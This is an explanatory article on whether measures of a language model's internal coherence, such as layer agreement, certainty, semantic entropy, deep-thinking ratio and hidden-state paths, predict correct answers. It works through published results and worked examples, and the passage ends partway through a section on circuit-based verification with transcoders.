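# Does internal coherence of a model's computation predict whether its output is correct?

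## What internal coherence and correctness mean

Internal coherence is the degree to which the parts of a language model's processing agree with one another while the model produces an answer. For example, processing is coherent when successive stages of the computation point to the same answer, the model gives that answer nearly all of the probability, and the answer stays the same when the question is repeated. A language model is a program that continues text, and its continuations are fluent whether or not they are true. People who rely on one would therefore like a way to tell which answers to trust without looking up every fact. Coherence is an obvious candidate, but a coherent answer is not necessarily correct.

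Researchers have tested that conclusion many times, mostly on small models that anyone can download and inspect. Their results differ, but some of the disagreement is only apparent, because "coherence" refers to several different measurements and correctness is easily confused with sincerity or confidence.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a stack of similar layers. The text enters as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the network holds a *hidden state*, a vector of (typically) several thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to it:

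$$h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + u^{\ell}$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $u^{\ell}$ is what the layer adds to it. Part of $u^{\ell}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's hidden state separately. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

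After the last layer, an output layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ and so obtains one score, or *logit*, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p(j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The model then either picks the most probable token or *samples* one, which means drawing it at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Small differences between draws can compound, especially when the model writes a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps before the answer. Two runs on the same question may therefore produce different reasoning and different answers.

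Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply the output layer early and read a provisional answer partway up the stack:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h^{\ell})$$

This is the *logit lens*, and its readings can be misleading. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens favoured certain vocabulary items until the very end of the network. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading in more than half of the layers was often the input token. In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024), Xie, Guo and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on a set of logic puzzles. The second-to-last layer put over 90% on "True" whatever the puzzle, so they had to rebalance each layer's readings before using them. Even after correction, the lens shows what information is present at a layer,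 which is not necessarily what the model uses there, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-specialists.

The other common instrument is the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". A successful probe shows that researchers can extract this information from the hidden states, but Xie and colleagues note that the model may not use it when it writes.

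### Five kinds of coherence

*Layer agreement* is how far the answers decoded from intermediate layers match the final one. Xie and colleagues define it, for a model with $L$ layers, as the share of earlier layers whose decoded answer $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ equals the final answer $\hat{y}^{L}$:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{L}\}$$

If a five-layer model answers "true" and the lens gives "false, true, true, true" for the first four layers, layer agreement is 3/4.

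*Pathway regularity* is how closely the computation behind an answer resembles the computation the model uses when it answers correctly. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) represents a reasoning step, such as "15 + 7 = 22", as a graph. The nodes are input tokens, internal features and output logits, and the edges show how they influence one another. The paper's hypothesis is that the graphs of correct steps differ in structure from those of incorrect steps. The pathway for 15 + 7 is regular if its graph resembles the model's graphs for additions it gets right. Because this definition depends on correctness, measuring pathway regularity requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

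*Certainty* is how concentrated the output probabilities are. Given "The capital of France is", a model that puts 97% on "Paris" is more certain than one that splits evenly between "Paris" and "Lyon". Several formulas are in use. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, average log-probability looks only at the tokens the model actually produced:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

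Values close to zero mean high certainty. (Perplexity, the exponential of this quantity with its sign reversed, puts answers in the same order.) Entropy takes in the whole distribution over the $V$ vocabulary entries at each position, and researchers then average it over the answer:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p(j \mid x, y_{<i}) \log p(j \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Low entropy means high certainty. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a further measure, self-certainty, which is the distance of the distribution from one that treats all tokens alike:

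$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\big(V \cdot p(j \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

A toy vocabulary of four tokens, with natural logarithms and a one-token answer, gives a feel for the three:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Log-probability of a top token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.71 | 0.79 | 1.27 |
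| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

Self-certainty gives every vocabulary entry equal weight, so it depends much more on how little probability the model assigns to unlikely tokens than on whether the most likely token has a probability of 90% or 95%.

*Sample agreement* is how often repeated samples from one model give the same answer. If eight of ten samples name Paris and two name Lyon, agreement on Paris is 80%. Free text complicates the counting, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by putting two answers in the same group when each implies the other, and then taking the entropy over groups $c$ instead of over wordings:

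$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

The full version calculates $P(c \mid x)$ from the probabilities of the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the samples, which gives the eight-to-two split a semantic entropy of 0.50. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" have a semantic entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings have 2.30.

*Statement consistency* means that the truth values a model assigns to related statements are logically compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example of three statements about height, which make Jane taller than Martha, Martha taller than Karen, and Karen taller than Jane. Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. A model that accepts all three must be wrong about at least one. If it accepts two and rejects the third, it is consistent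 but could still be wrong about all three.

Of these five, only layer agreement and pathway regularity are strictly internal. Certainty and sample agreement are indirect measures, which researchers take from output probabilities or finished answers in the hope that they reflect the model's internal computation. Statement consistency is usually indirect too, because the experimenter asks the model about each statement, though a probe could read the truth values from hidden states.

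Measures used as stand-ins for coherence may track it only loosely. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) had three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct) write ten reasoned answers to each question, and used certainty scores to pick one. They then recomputed the scores after cutting the links between reasoning steps, such as by blocking each step from attending to earlier ones or by shuffling the order. If the scores reflected the soundness of the argument, they should have become much worse at picking answers. They report that accuracy fell by less than 1% on average across five benchmarks, though some results changed more. With attention blocked, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 45.5% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mostly measure local fluency. That seems right, but the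 evidence is limited because some of the scores barely beat a random pick to begin with, so they had little accuracy to lose.

How well certainty tracks accuracy also varies. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorted sampled answers into five bins by certainty and correlated the bins with accuracy, for eight variants of reasoning models on four mathematics and science benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.53 for log-probability, 0.57 for entropy (with the sign reversed) and 0.61 for self-certainty, but individual results varied widely. On GPQA-Diamond, self-certainty correlated with accuracy at 0.996 for GPT-OSS-120B on its low reasoning setting and at −0.53 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Any single correlation is noisy with only five bins, but a measure that can change sign between models needs checking on each model before anyone relies on it.

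### Correct, honest, confident, calibrated

An answer is *correct* if it matches the facts or the valid solution, and *honest* if it matches what the model itself represents as true. A model that has learned a popular misconception from its training text may repeat it, which is honest but incorrect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists such copied errors among the sources of *hallucination*, the usual name for fluent, plausible output that is false or unsupported. A model that represents Canberra as the capital of Australia but outputs "Sydney" is neither correct nor honest. If it represented Sydney as the capital and output "Canberra", it would be correct by accident but still not honest. A measurement inside a model can't compare the answer with the facts. At best it shows how the answer relates to the model's own representations, so whether it indicates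 correctness depends on whether those representations are true.

A model is *confident* in an answer when it gives that answer high probability. It is *calibrated* if, over many answers, its probabilities match how often it is correct. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. They argue that models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict text, and that later training can undo this. They illustrate both points with GPT-4's results on multiple-choice questions.

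Calibration alone does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Separating answers requires a score that ranks correct ones above incorrect ones. The usual measure of this is *AUROC*, the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, while chance is 0.5, which is what the forecaster gets. Terminology varies between papers. Xie and colleagues, for example, use "calibration" for the ranking property, meaning that a higher score should go with a higher probability of being correct.

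AUROC does not account for how rare errors are. Zhao and colleagues tested their graph-based detector on Boolean logic steps written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and it reached a respectable AUROC of 0.76. But only 0.2% of the steps were wrong, and the detector's precision, the share of flagged steps that really were errors, averaged about 1% across thresholds. Although that is about five times better than flagging steps at random, a human checker would still find that almost all the flagged steps were false alarms.

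### From convergence to correctness

With the terms fixed, the tempting inference looks like this:

1. Computations that lead to correct answers tend to converge.
2. Computations that go wrong tend to scatter.
3. This answer came from a computation that converged.
4. So this answer is probably correct.

The first two premises entered the field as a hypothesis about sampling. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced majority voting over sampled chains of thought, argues that many sound arguments lead to the one right answer, while mistakes lead to various wrong ones. The idea is now in textbooks, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes incorrect reasoning paths as "likely to be diverse and lead to random errors". Some papers state the conclusion without the premises. For example, *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for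 hallucination detectors, treats low semantic entropy as a sign of "factual grounding".

Premise 1 gets most of the attention, but it cannot carry the conclusion by itself. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $c$ the share of its correct answers that are coherent, and $w$ the share of its wrong answers that are coherent. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a coherent answer is correct:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{coherent})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{coherent})} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{c}{w}$$

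The first fraction is the odds that the answer is correct before we look inside the model. Coherence affects the result only through the ratio $c/w$. If 90% of correct answers are coherent and 90% of wrong ones are too, premise 1 is true but coherence doesn't change the odds. If only 30% of correct answers are coherent but 5% of wrong ones are, premise 1 looks weak, yet coherence multiplies the odds by six. Coherence is evidence of correctness only if wrong answers are coherent less often than correct ones. If they are coherent more often, coherence is evidence that the answer is wrong.

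In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic argument for expecting errors to scatter (reprinted and analyzed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). When several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, he argued, it is probably true, because witnesses who were wrong could have told many different stories. If each witness is twice as likely to give a certain report when it is true as when it is false, five independent witnesses who agree multiply the odds that it is true by 2⁵, or 32. If the other four copied their story from the first, the odds only double. If each witness is equally likely to give the report either way, their agreement doesn't change the odds, however many there are. The philosopher Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that, in general, agreement among independent sources can strengthen existing credibility but cannot create it.

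Language models satisfy Lewis's conditions only in part. Ten samples from one model come from the same weights and training text. If the model learned a falsehood from that text, ten matching samples are no better evidence than one. Layers are even less independent, since each hidden state is the previous one plus an addition, so neighbouring layers agree to some extent by construction. The number of possible wrong answers also varies with the question. A true-or-false question has only one, so any two errors on it match. A birthday has 364, and when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, they received three different wrong dates, as premise 2 predicts.

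The evidence supports premise 2 for many errors. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. But they claim only to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning a different random draw would have produced a different answer. They exclude lies and mistakes that a model makes consistently.

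*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, the error in its average behaviour over at least 30 samples per question, and variance, the deviation of single samples from that average. Variance's share of the total is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is inconsistent. This share rose with the length of the reasoning in all the models tested, which supports premise 2 on long, hard problems. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on the easier questions of the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the variance share held steady or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy.

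In the same study, Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of samples. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias did not change. Voting therefore removes scattered errors but leaves coherent ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. For simplicity, suppose also that each answer is either coherent or not, although real scores are graded and need a cut-off. If 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones are coherent, then 720 correct answers and 60 wrong ones are coherent. A coherent answer is therefore right 92% of the time (720 out of 780), compared with 80% for all answers.

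The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. The probability that the correct answer is coherent and the wrong one is not is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The probability of a tie is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. The AUROC is therefore 0.63 + 0.34/2 = 0.80.

Suppose a stronger model gets 950 answers right and 50 wrong. Again, 90% of the correct answers (855) are coherent. But this model makes far fewer scattered mistakes, and 80% of its wrong answers (40) are coherent.

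| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all answers | 80% | 95% |
| Correct answers that are coherent | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that are coherent | 30% | 80% |
| Accuracy on coherent answers | 92% | 95.5% |
| AUROC of coherence | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The coherence check is nearly useless for the stronger model. It raises accuracy from 95% across all answers to 95.5% among accepted ones, whereas it raised the weaker model's accuracy from 80% to 92%. The accuracy of accepted answers alone would suggest that the check had improved, because it rose from 92% to 95.5%. For a yes-or-no score like this one, AUROC equals $(1 + c - w)/2$, where $c$ and $w$ are the fractions of correct and wrong answers that the check accepts. AUROC shows the decline because it does not depend on how often the model is right.

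Discarding the weaker model's incoherent answers removes 140 wrong answers and 80 right ones, a tradeoff many users would accept. Doing the same with the stronger model removes 10 wrong answers and 95 right ones, and 40 of its 50 errors still pass the check.

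## When a model's layers agree on an answer

In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that a model's layers agreed more on correct answers than on wrong ones. This suggests that an answer most layers already favour is more trustworthy than one that appears only near the output. But in 2026, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, tended to be right more often when a larger share of their tokens took shape only in the last layers. Differences in what each group measured, and at which tokens, explain most of the apparent conflict over whether early convergence is a good sign.

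### Weighting votes by layer agreement

Xie and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B on four sets of true-or-false questions. BoolQ asks about a passage of text. CoinFlip describes people who each flip or don't flip a coin, then asks whether the coin is still heads up. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter both require three steps of deduction, but PrOntoQA uses made-up concepts while ProofWriter uses ordinary words. The answer is always the single token "True" or "False", so the logit lens gives one provisional answer per layer that is easy to compare with the final one.

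Xie and colleagues rebalanced each layer's readings by splitting the probability between "True" and "False" and finding the median share for "True" over the whole dataset. They counted the layer's answer as "True" only if its share for "True" was at or above that median. For example, if a layer's median is 93%, a question where it puts 95% on "True" counts as "True", and one where it puts 91% counts as "False". This makes about half of each layer's answers "True". That was reasonable for these datasets, where half the correct answers were "True", but the method won't work for someone who has a single question or doesn't know the balance of true and false answers.

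Layer agreement can be higher for sound reasoning than for flawed reasoning, as in an example from Mistral-7B on PrOntoQA. The question lists rules about invented creatures, states that Polly is a jompus and asks whether Polly is amenable. One chain of thought applied the rules correctly, concluded "False" and had a layer agreement of 0.875. Another relied on a made-up rule that jompuses are impuses, wrongly concluded "True" and had a layer agreement of 0.656. The difference amounts to seven of the model's 32 layers.

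Xie and colleagues then used layer agreement to weight votes. They sampled 40 chains of thought per question and gave each answer $a$ the total layer agreement of the chains that ended in it:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{i:\ \hat{y}_i = a} A_i$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the final answer of chain $i$, and $A_i$ is its layer agreement. Suppose three of five chains answer "True" with a layer agreement of 0.5 each, and two answer "False" with 0.8 each. A plain majority vote returns "True", but the weighted vote returns "False" by 1.6 to 1.5.

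The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets. The fourth column is for a vote weighted by certainty, measured as the gap between the final probabilities of the top two tokens.

| Model | One chain of thought | Majority vote | Vote weighted by certainty | Vote weighted by layer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9 | 68.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 |
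| Mistral-7B | 71.2 | 74.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 76.8 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.6 |

Xie and colleagues report that layer agreement improves accuracy by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points over a single chain of thought. The gain is 0.6 to 1.7 points over an ordinary majority vote and 0.2 to 1.2 points over the certainty weights. So the intermediate layers seem to hold a little information about correctness that the final probabilities lack. On PrOntoQA, where Llama-2-7B was guessing, weighting by layer agreement left its accuracy at 49%.

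Layer agreement is also a poor way to compare prompts. Chain-of-thought prompting made answers more accurate but lowered layer agreement. Xie and colleagues suspect that the late layers don't fully use the information in the middle layers. In Llama-2-7B, their probes distinguished true from false propositions more accurately in the middle layers than in later ones.

### Tokens that settle late

Chen and colleagues compared whole probability distributions instead of single answers, and did so at every token of a response. For each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, they took the logit-lens distribution $p_t^{\ell}$ and measured its distance from the final distribution $p_t^{L}$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

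$$D_t^{\ell} = H\!\left(\frac{p_t^{L} + p_t^{\ell}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_t^{L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_t^{\ell})$$

$H$ is entropy. In bits, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no tokens in common. The *settling depth* $c_t$ is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. The *deep-thinking ratio* (DTR) is the share of a response's $T$ tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of the model's $L$ layers:

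$$c_t = \min\{\ell : D_t^{\ell} \le 0.5\}, \qquad \mathrm{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\{c_t \ge \lceil 0.85L \rceil\}$$

GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, so a token must settle at layer 31 or later to count. If two out of ten tokens do, the ratio is 20%. On one geometry problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, a correct response from this model had a ratio of 19.0% and a wrong one had 13.9%. The ratio measures late changes in the lens reading, and calling these "deep-thinking" is an interpretation. The ratio does not count a token that comes close to its final distribution early and then drifts away again.

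The ratio correlated with accuracy modestly better than self-certainty, the best of the certainty measures. Over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the ratio's correlation averaged 0.687 and self-certainty's averaged 0.605. The ratio did better in 20 of the 32. Its correlation was negative in two, both on AIME 2024: −0.19 for GPT-OSS-20B on its medium reasoning setting and −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Self-certainty's correlation was negative in three.

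Correct answers can come with both late settling and high certainty. Settling depth measures the layer at which a token's distribution takes its final form, and certainty measures how concentrated the final distribution is. A distribution can therefore keep changing until layer 31 and still end with 99% on one word. For GPT-OSS-120B on its low setting, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond correlated at 0.976 with the deep-thinking ratio and at 0.996 with self-certainty.

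More seriously, the result depends on how one measures distance. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.87 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.63 using cosine similarity between hidden states, and −0.70 using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another standard distance between distributions. Chen and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is numerically unstable here, which may be right, but a finding that changes sign with the choice of distance needs a replication that fixes the distance in advance. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports a similar problem with MiniMax-M2, which settled 26% to 47% of the way through the network by a cosine measure and 89% to 94% by KL divergence.

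### How much a correlation over five bins can show

Each of the 32 correlations for the deep-thinking ratio is computed from only five bins of responses, as are the correlations for certainty. With five independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and 12 of the 32 do.

Binning also hides how much individual responses vary. Suppose the five bins have accuracies of 60%, 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the top bin is only eight points more accurate than the bottom one. Using the bins to separate right responses from wrong ones would give an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. A correlation of 0.687 therefore doesn't show how far a user can trust any one response.

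A voting experiment gives a better idea of the deep-thinking ratio's practical value. Chen and colleagues drew 48 responses per problem, kept the half with the highest ratios and took a majority vote among those. Accuracy was higher than with a vote over all 48 by 0 to 2.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B on its medium setting and by 0 to 3.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, depending on the benchmark. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a two-point gain there is less than one problem. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-120B did better with responses selected by self-certainty (76.0%, against 74.7% for the deep-thinking ratio).

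The larger benefit was that the method generated about 50% fewer tokens. It computed the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each response and abandoned the low-scoring half of the responses. On these problems, 50 tokens are far too few to reach an answer, so the ratio can't be measuring agreement between layers about the answer at that point.

### Why both results can hold

Xie and colleagues measured only the answer token, while Chen and colleagues averaged over every token in responses that could be tens of thousands of tokens long. Within one response, the reasoning tokens might settle in later layers while the answer, once the reasoning has produced it, settles in earlier ones. Chen and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS-120B in which the answer "13" settled in earlier layers after it first appeared.

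Other evidence on answer tokens weakly supports Xie and colleagues. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, studied multiple-choice answers from five models with the tuned lens, a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. For every answer, they found the layer after which the top choice no longer changed. This layer was later for wrong answers than for right ones in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset. But the correlation between a later layer and error was below 0.3 in 58 of the 85, and it never exceeded 0.48. On BoolQ without its passages, it ranged from −0.17 to 0.16.

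How early the layers settle on a word also depends on the kind of word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) recorded the layer at which a model's final choice of token first became the top reading. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, this happened around layer 5 for determiners such as "the" and around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-120B, where "and" and "is" settled early and the results of calculations settled late. A response made up mostly of connecting phrases will therefore have a lower deep-thinking ratio than one full of calculations, even if the model processes each kind of word the same way in both.

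This could make the ratio partly a measure of length. Wrong responses tend to be long, and if the extra text is mostly easy words, it lowers the ratio. The wrong answer to the geometry problem was 27,724 tokens long and the correct one was 3,725. Using shortness alone as the predictor gave an average correlation of 0.594, close to that of self-certainty. But length isn't the whole explanation. In three of the 32 combinations, all with GPT-OSS-120B on its low setting, longer responses were more accurate, and the deep-thinking ratio still correlated positively with accuracy (0.93, 0.98 and 0.31).

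The relationship between response length and accuracy also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted responses to the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among moderately short responses and fell to 44.4% in the longest group. For QwQ and Qwen3, unusual length did not indicate failure.

When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning setting, accuracy went up and the deep-thinking ratio went down. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each token needs less revision in late layers. Layer agreement similarly dropped under chain-of-thought prompting. Both scores may help rank responses from one model under one setting, but neither is a reliable way to compare different models or settings.

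Difficulty may also explain the difference. Layer agreement was higher on BoolQ than on the logic and coin puzzles, so in a mixed set of questions, layers may converge early mostly on the easy ones, which the model usually gets right. Competition problems are all hard, and a response with little late revision may have skipped necessary work. Neither study tested this explanation by running its score on the other's tasks.

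The models have also changed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that answer probability often rose sharply near the last layers, and that DeepSeek-R1's training strengthened this pattern in a model with 32 billion parameters but much less in one with 7 billion. Late commitment also occurs outside reasoning models. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) asked Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B about obscure facts, and both fixed their final token at least 85% of the way through the network, with or without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

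### Wrong answers converge too

Layer agreement can separate right answers from wrong ones only if the two form differently, and in multiple-choice tests they often form similarly. Gupta and colleagues found that models first bring the permitted options to the top of the readings, then choose among them in later layers. They confirmed this by copying a hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied later.

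Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the layer at which a model's eventual choice rises most sharply in the ranking of options. They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four datasets. This layer barely changed between datasets. For Qwen3-4B it was layer 25 on all four datasets, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 18 of 32 on three of them. Before this layer, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

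By layer 25, Qwen3-4B had settled on an answer almost as firmly for hard questions as for easy ones, but it was right much less often on the hard ones. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model's eventual choice had an average rank of 1.01 at that layer, where 1 is the top, and the layer's accuracy was 87%. On the graduate-level SuperGPQA, the average rank was 1.05 and the accuracy was 40%.

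As a rough calculation, suppose a 32-layer model has no information about a four-option answer before layer 18, its decision layer, and never changes its choice afterwards. Of the 31 layers before the last, 14 match the final answer and the other 17 match it a quarter of the time by chance. Average layer agreement is then 59% for both right and wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's ranking did keep shifting after layer 18, so agreement could still differ somewhat between right and wrong answers in real models. Such late shifts don't always help, and on SuperGPQA the same model's accuracy fell from 41% at its decision layer to 32% at the output. Pressure from a user can also change an answer in the late layers.

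Open questions show the same pattern. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) put 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of, to four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each answer and layer, Rana computed a centroid, the average hidden state over all questions to which the model gave that answer, right or wrong. Rana then tested on new questions whether the centroid nearest to the hidden state matched the model's reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, matches jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The other models showed a similar jump at a single layer, between 62% and 71% of the way through the network.

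Near the output, the nearest centroid matched the model's own answer for 86% to 94% of the questions. When Rana built the centroids from the true answers instead, the nearest one matched the true answer for only 61% to 75%. The hidden state therefore follows the answer the model is about to give, and wrong answers have well-defined regions, as right answers do. These regions also affect the output. At 90% of the way through the network, moving the hidden state from the wrong answer's centroid to the right one corrected 83% to 97% of errors, while a random move of the same size corrected 2% to 4%.

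A model's internal computation can help distinguish some kinds of error. Rana separated errors into near misses, where the model picks the right option when shown a list, and gaps in knowledge. In near misses, the right answer's centroid was already among the nearest at the layer of the jump. The centroid's rank distinguished near misses from gaps with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.66 for the model's average log-probability. This helps researchers study errors but not catch them, because finding the right answer's centroid requires knowing the right answer.

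### The path of the hidden state

It is also possible to compare layers without decoding any answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the hidden states of all tokens in a response at each layer. The averages $\bar{h}^{0}, \bar{h}^{1}, \dots, \bar{h}^{L}$ form a path from input to output. Two quantities describe it, the size of the steps and the angle $\theta$ between successive states, each relative to the direct change from start to finish:

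$$\mathrm{Mag} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{\lVert \bar{h}^{\ell+1}-\bar{h}^{\ell}\rVert}{\lVert \bar{h}^{L}-\bar{h}^{0}\rVert}, \qquad \mathrm{Ang} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\frac{\theta(\bar{h}^{\ell},\bar{h}^{\ell+1})}{\theta(\bar{h}^{0},\bar{h}^{L})}$$

In Qwen2-7B, correct responses took longer paths with smaller changes of angle. The longer paths resemble the late revisions that Chen and colleagues observed, while the smaller changes of angle are closer to the agreement that Xie and colleagues measured, so even within one method "coherent" doesn't describe correct responses very well. Wang and colleagues subtract the angle change (Ang) from the path length (Mag) to get a score called CoE-R. A second score, CoE-C, treats each step as a complex number with the same length and angle, which reduces the effect of extreme values.

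The table shows each score's AUROC, averaged over seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, next to entropy's AUROC.

| Type of question | Entropy | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Reasoning | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Knowledge | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

These are clear improvements over entropy, but outside mathematics the scores still rank a wrong response above a right one about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues call the method label-free because it needs no training on marked answers, but they did compare right and wrong responses from Qwen2-7B to find out whether higher or lower values of each quantity go with correctness. That relationship may not hold for every model. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.38, so it ranked wrong responses above right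 ones more often than not, while CoE-C reached 0.77 using the same steps and angles. Zhao and colleagues later used Chain-of-Embedding as a baseline for their graph-based detector.

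## The computational graph of a reasoning step

Layer readings and hidden-state paths describe each layer as a whole, so they can show that a layer changed the provisional answer but not which of its components did. Zhao and colleagues developed a method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), that breaks each layer into thousands of small parts, records how the active ones influence one another at each reasoning step, and uses that record to predict whether the step is right. This makes CRV the most direct test of pathway regularity. They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in October 2025 and revised the paper in February 2026.

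### The four stages

The first stage replaces part of the model. The feed-forward network in each layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), consists of thousands of units called neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, proposed a substitute. A *transcoder* is a wider network that learns to turn the same inputs into nearly the same outputs as the MLP, but with only a few of its units, called *features*, active at a time. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used, an input $x$ gives

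$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

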